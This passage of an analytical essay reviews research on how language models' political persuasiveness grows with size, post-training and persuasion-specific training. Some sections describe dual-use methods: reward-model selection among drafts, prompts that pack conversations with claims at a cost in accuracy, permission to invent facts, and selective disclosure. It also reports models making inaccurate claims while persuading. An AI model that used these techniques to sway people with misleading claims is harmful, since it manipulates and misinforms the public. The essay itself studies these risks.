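Davinci was the largest GPT-3 model, and OpenAI trained the original version only to predict text. If Goldstein and colleagues used that version, a model with no post-training changed people's beliefs by imitating examples. It is less clear how much of the change came from the quality of the writing. Many readers would have known little about these subjects, and just reading that Saudi Arabia had made the promise might have convinced some of them. The experiment had no group that read only that statement.

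People can raise the effect by choosing among the model's articles. Goldstein and colleagues discarded 2 of the 18 articles because they failed to make the intended claim, and agreement rose to 45.6%. When they also improved the prompts and counted only the most persuasive of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the original propaganda. Selecting articles by measured belief change counts as training for persuasion in the sense used here. The 52.7% may also be partly luck, because with noisy measurements the best of three articles tends to look better than it is.

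CSET had earlier reported a similar result from a team of people and GPT-3. The share of survey respondents opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 wrote and people selected. Neither study shows what post-training adds, because neither compared GPT-3 with a post-trained version of the same model.

### The same model before and after post-training

To isolate an untrained ability, researchers would test a base model and retest it after each stage of post-training, using the same prompt each time. Any difference beyond chance would come from the added training. Researchers have made such comparisons for several other properties.

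*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tests whether 41 open models can track a character's false beliefs. For instance, if someone moves Anna's keys while she is out, the model should predict that she will look where she left them. The researchers gave base and instruction-tuned models the same passages to complete. They recognised that this might be unfair to the 21 tuned models, which had learned to answer questions, so they tested those models again with questions in the format each had trained on.

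*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares base models with their tuned versions on statements that both treat as true, such as the location of a city. The tuned version was more stable in 77.8% of the comparisons, but the size and direction of the difference varied. Sun and Wang analyzed public models and found significant gaps between pre-trained and post-trained models but none between different kinds of post-training. The groups may also have differed in other ways.

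None of these studies measured whether people's beliefs changed. No published persuasion experiment appears to compare a base model with its own post-trained versions. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their open models identical tuning but did not test the untuned versions.

Such an experiment would need more than one prompt, since a base model may respond poorly to an instruction that a tuned model understands. Suppose researchers test three versions of one model, with each prompt worded identically for all three, and find these persuasive effects in percentage points:

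| Version of the model | Opening of an article to continue | Direct instruction to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5 | 1 |
| After instruction tuning | 5 | 5 |
| After training on human approval | 8 | 8 |

The first column shows that the base model could already persuade people and that instruction tuning only made the ability easier to prompt. If the researchers had used only the direct instruction, they would have credited tuning with a gain of 4 points. Training on human approval added 3 points under both prompts, so it probably made the model more persuasive. The researchers would also have to search the tuning data for requests such as "write a persuasive essay", since a model tuned on them would have been trained to persuade.

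The experiment would be large but feasible. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, researchers would need about 1,600 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two versions. They would need about 14,000 per version to detect a 1-point difference. Adjusting for readers' starting opinions would reduce both numbers.

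## Written political messages from 24 models: persuasion and model size

The closest equivalent for persuasion to GPT-3's arithmetic graph is in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the published version of their 2024 preprint. They had 24 language models of very different sizes write short political messages, then measured how much the messages changed readers' opinions. Persuasiveness rose with model size, but gradually.

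Twenty-two of the models were open models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, from the Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon families. The researchers tuned the pre-trained version of each on the same 10,000 examples of general instructions and good responses. They did not try to train any model for persuasion. They report removing refusals and references to AI from the examples but don't mention removing requests for persuasive writing, so a few may have remained. The other two models were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which OpenAI and Anthropic had post-trained by their own methods.

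In a pilot study with 2,325 people, the researchers compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each tuned on a different public dataset, with Meta's own tuned version. They found no significant difference in persuasiveness. But if each version had about 500 readers, the pilot could easily have missed a difference of 3 or 4 points.

For the main experiment, each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US policy issues, 720 in total. Some argued for conservative positions, such as tighter restrictions at the border, and others for liberal ones, such as letting convicted felons vote. The researchers randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to one issue each. About three quarters read a message from a model, 5% read a human-written message that earlier research had found persuasive, and 20% read nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about the issue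 on scales from 0 to 100.

### What a tenfold increase in size adds

A message from a model of average size, which Hackenburg and colleagues put at 37.9 billion parameters, moved readers 5.77 percentage points towards its position. They described the relation between size and persuasive effect with a straight line:

effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × (ln N − m)

Here N is the number of parameters, ln is the natural logarithm, and m is a constant that sets the zero point at the average model. Multiplying N by ten adds 2.303 to its logarithm, so the effect rises by 1.26 × 2.303, or about 2.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 0.65 to 1.87, or 1.5 to 4.3 points per tenfold increase.

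Each tenfold increase in model size adds the same 2.9 points, but the researchers call this diminishing returns because each increase requires ten times as many extra parameters as the one before. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters takes 9 billion more, going from 10 billion to 100 billion takes 90 billion more, and going from 100 billion to 1 trillion takes 900 billion more.

The paper describes leading models as "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size or smaller. That is an odd description of the fitted line, which predicts a gap of 2.9 points for a tenfold difference in size, or half the average effect. It fits the direct comparisons between individual models better. For example, Qwen1.5-7B, with about 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discloses the size of its models, so the researchers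 assumed 300 billion parameters for both commercial models. With that assumption, the line predicts a gap of 1.26 × ln(300/7), or about 4.7 points, between Qwen1.5-7B and Claude 3 Opus.

Chance could explain part of this tension. The researchers divided the people who read AI messages equally among four size groups, and the group of smallest models contained 14 of them. Qwen1.5-7B therefore had only about 350 readers, compared with about 2,400 for Claude 3 Opus. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error on the difference between the two models' ratings is about 3.4 points either way, and the experiment would miss a true gap of 4.7 points about one time in five. Models of the same size also differ, so Qwen1.5-7B may be better than the line predicts. Persuasiveness may also level off among the largest models, which would make the line too steep at the top. The comparison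 shows only that any gap between Qwen1.5-7B and Claude 3 Opus is too small for this experiment to detect reliably, so the two may not be equally persuasive.

The two commercial models also complicate the size comparison because their post-training differed from that of the open models. Training on human approval could have made them more persuasive, in which case the line overstates the effect of size. Hackenburg and colleagues think it unlikely that the companies had instead made their models less persuasive, because both readily wrote every message.

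### Looking for a jump

If persuasive ability appeared suddenly at some size, a straight line would fit badly. Suppose every model below 10 billion parameters moved readers by 2 points and every larger one by 9. The line would be too high just below 10 billion and too low just above it. Adding a cubic term would improve the fit by letting the curve flatten at both ends and steepen in the middle.

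Hackenburg and colleagues tried adding a quadratic term and then a cubic one, and neither significantly improved the fit. The positive slope remained when they allowed for differences between model families, left out the smallest model, or assumed that the commercial models had a trillion parameters or more. This counts against a large jump in persuasiveness between 70 million parameters and the size of the leading models of 2024. Each of the smallest models had too few readers to rule out a small jump.

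The published paper also compares the straight line with several other curves, an analysis the researchers had not preregistered (committed to before seeing the data). A log-logistic curve, which levels off as models get larger, fit best, but its advantage was small. When the researchers predicted each model's result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for this curve and 1.47 for the straight line.

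These similar fits give quite different forecasts. The log-logistic curve predicts that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion, while the straight line predicts a gain of 5.8 points. The researchers make the same observation about a power law, which implies a gain of perhaps 5 points, and note that the difference could matter in an election. Persuasiveness didn't jump within the range they measured, but we can't predict from this experiment with much confidence how persuasive far larger models would be.

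Model size mattered more on some issues than on others. Messages about affirmative action had a small average effect that grew little with size, while messages about veterans' healthcare had a larger effect that kept growing. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in the preprint that the proportional gain may be similar on both. For example, if doubling a model's size raises one effect from 2 to 2.5 points and another from 4 to 5, both grow by 25%, although the second gains twice as many points.

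After accounting for issue and model size, persuasiveness varied more between individual messages (standard deviation 3.42 points) than between models (0.98 points). If message effects follow a normal distribution, the best of three messages would on average be 2.9 points more persuasive than a typical one, which equals the gain from a tenfold increase in model size. A campaign would have to test messages on people to find the best one, and such selection counts as training for persuasion.

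### A threshold for persuasion or for usable messages

Larger models might persuade better because they make better arguments, or because they follow the prompt more often. To find out which, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message one point for being legible, one for being on the assigned topic and one for arguing the assigned side. Two of them scored 200 messages by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. They then used GPT-4, whose scores had matched these 96% of the time, to score all the messages.

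Models with an average task-completion score of 2 or less out of 3 had no estimated persuasive effect. Between 2.5 and 3, the effect rose steeply with the score. Larger models scored higher, and the two commercial models scored 3. When the researchers adjusted for this score, the relation between model size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Message length, readability, variety of vocabulary, moral language and emotional language did not significantly predict which models were more persuasive.

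This looks like a threshold in persuasive ability, but it could arise even if all the models argued equally well. Suppose that every model writes clear messages on the right topic, and that each message moves readers 8 points towards whichever side it takes. The models differ only in how often they take the assigned side:

| Messages on the assigned side | Average task-completion score | Persuasive effect |
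|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.0 |
| 75% | 2.75 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 2.90 | 6.4 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 8.0 |

The first model has no average effect because half its messages push readers the wrong way. It persuades as well as the last model but follows instructions less reliably. Real models also failed in other ways, such as writing incoherently. The low scores show that small models often failed to produce a usable message, and we can learn little from unusable messages about how well a model can argue.

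The threshold therefore seems to apply mainly to writing a usable message. A small model that can't do this lacks persuasive ability in practice, since a campaign couldn't use its output. It fails because it lacks the general ability to write and follow instructions, which every developer trains for. Once a model has that ability, the evidence that greater size makes it more persuasive is weak.

The adjustment can't rule out such a gain. Size and task completion rise together, so the experiment has little power to separate their effects, and a real effect of size may not reach statistical significance. A dull argument and an excellent one can both score the same three points. Models that stay on topic may be better in ways nobody measured, such as choosing stronger evidence. The researchers also did not preregister this analysis. The preprint says that task completion "appears to account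 for" larger models' advantage, while the published paper more cautiously calls it a potential explanation that needs further testing. All 720 messages are public, so other researchers could compare only the usable ones to see whether size still matters.

### Comparing successive generations of models

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which compared five of its own Claude models from three generations. The models and human participants wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on less familiar topics, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated their support again. The measure of persuasiveness was the average change in rating.

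Each generation was more persuasive than the one before, among both the smaller, cheaper models and the larger ones. Claude 3 Opus did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from the human writers, who were non-experts competing for a bonus. Anthropic describes a scaling trend in which models become more persuasive as they get "larger and more capable". But it gives no parameter counts, and successive generations can differ in training data and post-training as well as size, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from scale.

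The control group read arguments against undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water, so the study also can't separate the effect of an argument from the effect of being asked the same policy question twice. Some readers may have raised their rating because they thought the researchers expected it. These problems affect the absolute size of the changes more than the ranking of the models. Persuasiveness also depended on the prompt, and the one that allowed models to invent facts and sources produced the most persuasive arguments on average.

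OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a persuasion test based on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to change it. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators rated the replies from 1 to 5. A model's percentile is the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the model is rated higher than a randomly chosen human one. This measures how persuasive a reply seems, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

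Ars Technica's *OpenAI: Our models are more persuasive than 82% of Reddit users* reported that GPT-3.5, the 2022 ChatGPT model, reached the 38th percentile. It put o1-mini, a September 2024 model that reasons before answering, at the 77th and the full o1 model in the high 80s. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* places GPT-4o, o1 and the newer o3-mini all between the 80th and 90th percentiles. This suggests a large gain after GPT-3.5, followed by a plateau.

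The percentile scale could produce much of this pattern by itself. Suppose ratings follow a normal distribution and each new model's average rating is half a standard deviation higher than the last. The models' percentiles would be 36, 50, 64, 76, 86 and 92, so the gains would shrink from 14 points to 6 even though the models improve by the same amount each time. A plateau near the 90th percentile is therefore weak evidence that persuasive ability has stopped improving.

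OpenAI also asked people which of two short political messages they found more persuasive. A version of o1 without the safety training that makes the model refuse some requests won 47.1% of comparisons with GPT-4o. OpenAI later reported that o1 won 53.3%. Both results are close to even, so o1 had no clear advantage in political writing despite being much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI does not disclose the size of either model, and it used extensive reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason, so this comparison, like Anthropic's, can't isolate the effect of size.

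Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared newer models with campaign advertising. In their first experiment, in August 2025, people talked with a chatbot, watched a campaign-style video or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the campaign video both argued that immigrants in the country illegally should be able to pay the lower college fees of state residents. Claude Sonnet 4 raised the share who agreed by 22.4 percentage points and xAI's Grok 4 by 18.8, compared with 13.5 for the campaign video. These are changes in the share of supporters, not in mean agreement. Conversations also tend to persuade more than written messages, by 41 to 52% in a later study by Hackenburg and colleagues, according to The Decoder.

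An earlier experiment had found no significant difference in persuasiveness between Claude 3.5 and humans, and Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general capability have since made models much more persuasive. Their results fit that explanation but don't rule out others, since the four models in their first experiment each came from a different company. The models' ranking also changed with the prompt. GPT-4.1 ranked second when the prompt only asked it to persuade and last when the prompt told it to rely on information. Grok 4 was the least persuasive overall, although xAI had reported that it scored twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. General ability is therefore a poor guide to which company's model will be most persuasive.

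### Models as a substitute audience

Experiments with thousands of people are expensive, so some researchers have models persuade other models. OpenAI has used two games for this. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which has an imaginary $100 to spend. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without GPT-4o guessing it.

OpenAI reports that the version of o1 without safety training got GPT-4o to pay in about 24% of MakeMePay conversations, compared with 79% for the equivalent version of o3-mini. Human judges, however, placed both models in the same range on ChangeMyView, and in the political comparison they preferred GPT-4o's messages to o3-mini's. These results can both be right because the tasks differ, but success in getting GPT-4o to pay is a poor substitute for measuring persuasion in people.

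Anthropic tried to automate its own experiment and found that models' scores for persuasiveness did not correlate well with human judgements. The company suggests that models may favour their own arguments or agree too readily with any argument.

*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025), a master's thesis, studied the effect of size within one model family, using models as the audience. The chat versions of Qwen1.5 with 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters took turns as persuader and sceptic, each playing a character with an invented biography. Roy measured the sceptic's beliefs by asking it several questions before and after the argument. Using a single family removes the differences between developers that complicate the comparisons above. Other differences in training between the four models could still affect the results, and the largest model is less than ten times the size of the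 smallest.

Roy's measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the probabilities the sceptic gives to different answers before and after the argument. It is zero if they stay the same and grows as they move apart, but it doesn't show the direction of the change. A sceptic that moves from 50% to 80% agreement gets the same score as one that moves from 50% to 20%, so an argument that backfires can count as persuasive. A larger problem is the assumption that a language model changes its answers for the same reasons a person changes an opinion. Roy chose model sceptics because time and resources were limited, and acknowledges that human sceptics would be ideal. Researchers could test the assumption by giving model sceptics Hackenburg and colleagues' 720 messages and checking whether they respond to the same ones as the human readers did.

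### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

Large developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a certain level. When OpenAI released o3-mini, its framework covered four categories: persuasion, cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated each as low, medium, high or critical, and its rules allowed release only if every rating was medium or below after safeguards. It rated both o1 and o3-mini medium for persuasion because they were about as persuasive in writing as people but did not outperform the best human writers.

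OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework's tracked categories in April 2025 and said it would handle the risk through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, defining the danger as a model that could be misused to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for persuasion. The company relied instead on its usage policy, which in 2024, according to Anthropic, prohibited using Claude for political campaigning and lobbying.

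## Conversations with 19 models: size against later training

In a conversation, a model can answer a person's objections, which a written message can't do. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue with British adults about politics. Among models with the same post-training, larger ones were more persuasive, but differences in post-training could matter more than a tenfold difference in compute.

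The researchers ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, covering 707 policy positions. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person rated three statements about an issue from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, and then exchanged messages with a model instructed to argue for one side. Afterwards they rated the statements again. People could stop after two turns and still get paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. In total, 42,357 people took part, and the study's figure of 76,977 participants counts each of them once for every experiment they joined.

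In the first experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o persuaded people more than a 200-word message by the same model. The message moved them 6.1 points, and the conversation moved them 2.94 points further. The paper gives this gain as 41%, but 2.94 is about 48% of 6.1. When the researchers asked participants again a month later, the effect had fallen to 3.2 points for the conversation and 3.0 for the message. The conversation's advantage had almost disappeared, though the margins of error on these later figures are a point or more, so a small advantage may have lasted.

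### Why the open models had identical tuning

Hackenburg and colleagues gave ten open models the same conversational tuning, so the remaining differences between them come from pre-training. Otherwise, if one company made the largest models and its tuning happened to make them more persuasive, a graph of persuasive effect against size would combine the effects of size and tuning.

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Persuasive effect (points) |
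|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5 billion | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 1.24 |
| Qwen1.5 | 1.8 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 1.68 |
| Qwen1.5 | 4 billion | 5.8 × 10²² | 3.07 |
| Qwen1.5 | 7 billion | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.44 |
| Qwen1.5 | 14 billion | 3.4 × 10²³ | 4.89 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 5.24 |
| Qwen1.5 | 32 billion | 7.7 × 10²³ | 7.35 |
| Qwen1.5 | 72 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.26 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.95 |
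| Llama 3 | 405 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 8.70 |

The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

effect = a + b × log₁₀(C)

Here C is the training compute and b is the gain from a tenfold increase in it. Among the identically tuned models, b was 1.83 points, with a 95% interval of 1.42 to 2.25. When the researchers added the models that companies had tuned themselves, b was 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13). The slope for written messages was steeper, at 2.9 points, but that was for a tenfold increase in parameters, not compute.

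The smallest model had no effect that the researchers could distinguish from zero. Persuasion in conversation meets Wei and colleagues' basic definition of an emergent ability, because the smallest model lacks it and larger ones have it. But it did not appear sharply. The largest step between neighbouring models in the table is 2.4 points, from the Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to the one with 7 billion, which used about three times the compute. Each figure has a margin of error of about a point, so the steps would be somewhat uneven even if the underlying rise were smooth. A curve fitted these models slightly better than a straight line, but the improvement was within statistical error.

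As far as the description of the data shows, nobody tuned these models for persuasion. The largest Llama model still moved people by 8.7 points, about as much as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which moved them by 8.4 points in the same experiment. A good deal of persuasive ability therefore comes from pre-training and general conversational tuning.

### Same size, different post-training

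Two versions of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model provide a direct test of how much post-training matters. The version the researchers tuned themselves had an effect of 6.26 points, and the chat version released by Alibaba, Qwen's developer, had an effect of 8.68. Both come from the same pre-trained model, so the 2.4-point gap must come from post-training or chance. The 95% intervals for the two effects don't overlap, and the gap is larger than the gain the researchers estimate for a tenfold increase in compute.

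Hackenburg and colleagues draw more attention to a comparison between two versions of GPT-4o. In the third experiment, the August 2024 version moved people by 8.62 points and the March 2025 version by 11.76. They report a difference of 3.50 points, averaged over every condition in that experiment, including those in which they had added their own persuasion training. Without that training, the difference was 3.15 points.

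The comparison assumes that the two versions are the same size. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either, and the researchers used Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for both. If OpenAI had also extended the pre-training between releases, post-training would not account for the whole difference.

OpenAI hasn't published what it changed in post-training either, so the study can't show whether the company was aiming for persuasion. With most prompts, the later version made 9.4 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 2.9 for the earlier one. That could be a side effect of training the model to give fuller answers or of training it on human approval. A developer who tracked only model size would have had no warning of this increase.

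Among the models that companies had tuned themselves, the researchers found no reliable gain in persuasiveness from size. The estimate was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. GPT-4.5, with an estimated five times the compute of GPT-4o, was less persuasive than GPT-4o's March version (10.51 points against 11.76). Grok-3, with about twelve times GPT-4o's compute, scored 9.05. Size may still matter in the largest models, because the interval includes the 1.83-point gain found among the identically tuned models, and each company's post-training could be hiding the effect of size.

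### Training a model to change minds

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much training for persuasion adds. They tested two methods, separately and together, on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The first trained the model to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, and the second used a version of GPT-4o as a reward model to pick the most promising of 12 drafts at each turn.

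| Training for persuasion | 8 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 | 7.64 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations | 6.72 | 7.81 |
| Selection by the reward model | 8.97 | 9.76 |
| Both | 9.07 | 9.93 |

Across the two models, imitation added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant, and selection added 2.32, with an interval from 1.89 to 2.75. Selection added 3.0 points on the smaller model, while moving to the larger model, which took about 50 times the compute to train, added 1.7. The small model with selection was more persuasive than the large one without it, and at least as persuasive as GPT-4o's August version, which scored 8.55 in this experiment.

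Imitation may have failed because how much people change their opinions depends heavily on who they are. Suppose a model argues equally well for lower rail fares in two conversations, and a student with no firm view moves 30 points while a railway accountant moves 2. If researchers keep only the conversations with the biggest changes, they keep the student's, even though the model argued no better in it. The reward model has less of this problem because it chooses among drafts written for the same person at the same point in the conversation.

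Selection had much less effect on models that companies had already tuned. It had no detectable effect in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third, where the reward model chose from 20 drafts. The average over both experiments was 0.63. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent drafts, so selecting the best one makes less difference. The mathematics supports this. If draft quality follows a normal distribution and the reward model ranks drafts perfectly, the best of 12 is on average 1.63 standard deviations better than a typical draft, and the best of 20 is 1.87. Going from 12 drafts to 20 therefore raises the gain by only 15%, while halving the variation between drafts halves the gain.

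Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use this method to build very persuasive systems. They also think a reward model could do better than theirs, which only compared drafts written from the same prompt. But a much larger model chose their small model's replies, and it had been trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Someone without an existing reward model would need similar data, so the warning applies more strongly to anyone who obtains one.

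Selection doesn't change the persuading model's weights, so the gain disappears without the reward model. Reinforcement learning can build the gain into the weights by rewarding a model for persuasive messages during training. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) did this with small Llama models, including one with 3 billion parameters, using another language model as the audience.

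Their approach comes from Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory about influencing someone by choosing what information to reveal. Suppose 30% of a dealer's used cars are sound, and a buyer will take a car only if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be sound. With no information she buys nothing, and with full information she buys the 30% that are sound. The dealer can do better by committing to an inspection that passes every sound car and three in seven of the unsound ones. Then 60% of the cars pass and half of those are sound, so she buys them all. This doubles his sales compared with full disclosure, even though the buyer knows how the inspection works.

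In Cheng and You's training, one model writes a message in favour of a claim, and a second model reads it and chooses a stance towards the claim. The first model's reward is:

reward = v(a) − v₀

Here v(a) increases with how strongly the chosen stance a favours the claim, and v₀ is the value the first model could expect without sending a message. Training adjusts only the first model's weights to increase this reward. Cheng and You report that the small models became significantly more persuasive, to a level comparable to large ones, and that the gains held when other models were the audience.

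This shows that training can make a small model better at changing another model's answers, but it is weaker evidence about people. The 45 people who reviewed 149 of the conversations for Cheng and You judged only whether the audience model had reacted reasonably.

### What the persuasive conversations contained

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and the others added a strategy. The most successful one told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence. Across all the experiments, this information prompt raised the effect by 2.29 points, from about 8.3 with the basic prompt to about 10.6.

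The table shows the results of the third experiment and the claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims the model made per conversation.

| Strategy in the prompt | Difference from the basic prompt (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Present facts and evidence | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Use techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.16 | 12.8 |
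| None (basic prompt) | 0 | 4.3 |
| Tell stories | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Show that other people agree | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Draw out the person's views before arguing | −3.47 | 2.4 |

Strategies that produced more claims generally persuaded people more. On average, persuasion rose by 0.30 points with each additional claim. The researchers also predicted the claim density of each condition from the model, its training, the prompt and the use of personal information, then tested how well these predictions accounted for differences in persuasive effect. Claim density explained 44% of the variation between conditions, and 75% among the models that companies had tuned. The results were similar when the researchers used participants' ratings of how much they had learned instead of the number of claims.

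The prompts were assigned at random but the number of claims was not, so it is hard to say how much of the effect the claims caused. A model that tries to present evidence may also write longer replies or sound more confident. The number of claims also doesn't explain everything. In the table, conversations about what other people think contained almost three times as many claims as those with the basic prompt but were slightly less persuasive.

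Differences between models show the same thing. The next table covers the four models in the third experiment and averages over versions with and without the reward model. A claim counted as accurate if the fact-checking version of GPT-4o scored it above 50 out of 100.

| Model | Prompt | Claims per conversation | Share of claims with an accurate rating | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
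| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Other prompts | 2.9 | 90% | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Information | 10.9 | 84% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Other prompts | 9.4 | 78% | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Information | 27.8 | 62% | 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | Other prompts | 8.3 | 82% | 10.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Information | 22.3 | 72% | 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | Other prompts | 13.0 | 73% | 9.0 |
| Grok-3 | Information | 35.3 | 45% | 11.8 |

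Grok-3 made the most claims with either kind of prompt but was never the most persuasive. GPT-4o's August version made slightly more claims with the information prompt than the March version did with the other prompts, but it was still 1.4 points less persuasive. OpenAI's later post-training therefore seems to have done more than add facts, perhaps by improving which facts the model chose or how it used them in an argument.

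Giving the models personal information about participants made them only slightly more persuasive. The researchers put each person's initial rating and written explanation into the prompt, and also trained models and reward models on data that included details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added as much as 1 point. This suggests that people mostly respond to the same arguments, since tailoring helps only if different arguments persuade different people. A campaign could gain much more from the information prompt, which requires no personal data.

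### The cost in accuracy

The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 of the claims, and it rated 81% as accurate. Its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages (a correlation of 0.84). All of those messages came from GPT-4o's August version, so the comparison is weaker evidence that the scores are reliable for models such as Grok-3.

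Several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for GPT-4o's March version than for its August version. It fell by 2.2 points when the reward model chose the open models' replies. With the information prompt, all four models in the table above became less accurate, and more than half of Grok-3's claims failed the check.

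False claims could make these conversations more persuasive, or they could be a by-product of making so many claims. If a model can state ten solid facts about rail fares and the prompt pushes it to produce 25, the other 15 are likely to be weaker. The researchers tested the first possibility by telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher and its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, though the latter difference could be due to chance.

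This is a weak test because the instruction changed so little. It shows that a few more false claims didn't help, but not what would happen if most of a model's claims were false. A second analysis also found that, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not reliably more persuasive.

A model can be more persuasive without being less accurate. Among the identically tuned models, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Imitating successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without a detectable change in persuasiveness. Accuracy seems to fall mainly when prompts or training push a model to make more claims than it can support.

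To estimate the effect of combining the most successful methods, the researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. The persuasive effect in these was 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 over all conversations. Among people who initially disagreed with the language model's position, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The language models made 22.5 claims per conversation in these 500 conversations, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

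### Opinions about candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied elections instead of policy issues. It appeared in *Nature* on the same day that the British study appeared in *Science*. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*).

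The nearest figure in the British study is the 15.2-point average among people who initially disagreed. The two aren't directly comparable, because the countries, questions and models differ. But a gap in this direction is plausible. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which information changed voters' minds more when it was about candidates they knew less well. Most Americans already knew a great deal about Harris and Trump, while few people in Britain will have heard the main arguments on all 707 policy positions.

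### Extrapolating to 100 times more compute

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated from their fitted line that each tenfold increase in compute would add 1.59 points to a model's persuasive effect. With 100 times the compute of the leading models of early 2025, the predicted gain is about 3.19 points, on top of a starting effect of 10.6. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than that, so they conclude that new post-training methods are more likely than greater size to increase persuasiveness.

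That conclusion is sound for a tenfold increase in compute but too strong for a hundredfold one. The 3.50-point difference between the GPT-4o versions includes conditions that used the researchers' own reward model. Without those conditions, the difference is 3.15 points, about the same as the predicted gain from 100 times more compute. That predicted gain ranges from 2.1 to 4.3 points when only uncertainty in the slope is counted.

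The projected gain also depends on which models are used to estimate the slope. With the slope for identically tuned models, a hundredfold increase in compute would give a gain of about 3.7 points. With the slope for the companies' own models, it would give 0.6. The first is the better estimate of the effect of size, but it comes from models with at most 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4.5 used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a model with a hundred times its compute would have over 500 times the compute of the largest identically tuned model. The GPT-4.5 figure is a guess from industry insiders, who put its compute at about ten times that of GPT-4.

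The data also don't show whether the line is straight or slowly flattening. The effect rose by about 3.1 points per tenfold increase in compute between the Qwen models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, but by only 1.4 between the 7-billion-parameter model and the largest Llama. This looks like levelling off, but the two rates are closer, at 2.2 and 1.9, if we divide the series at the 14-billion-parameter model instead. The difference between a straight line and a flattening one would grow with every further increase in compute.

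The extrapolation also holds everything except size constant. It estimates what a larger model would gain with post-training typical of the study period, so it doesn't forecast how persuasive actual new models will be, since they also get new post-training. The persuasive effect rose gradually as compute increased more than 10,000-fold, which gives some reason to doubt that greater size alone will produce a sudden surge.

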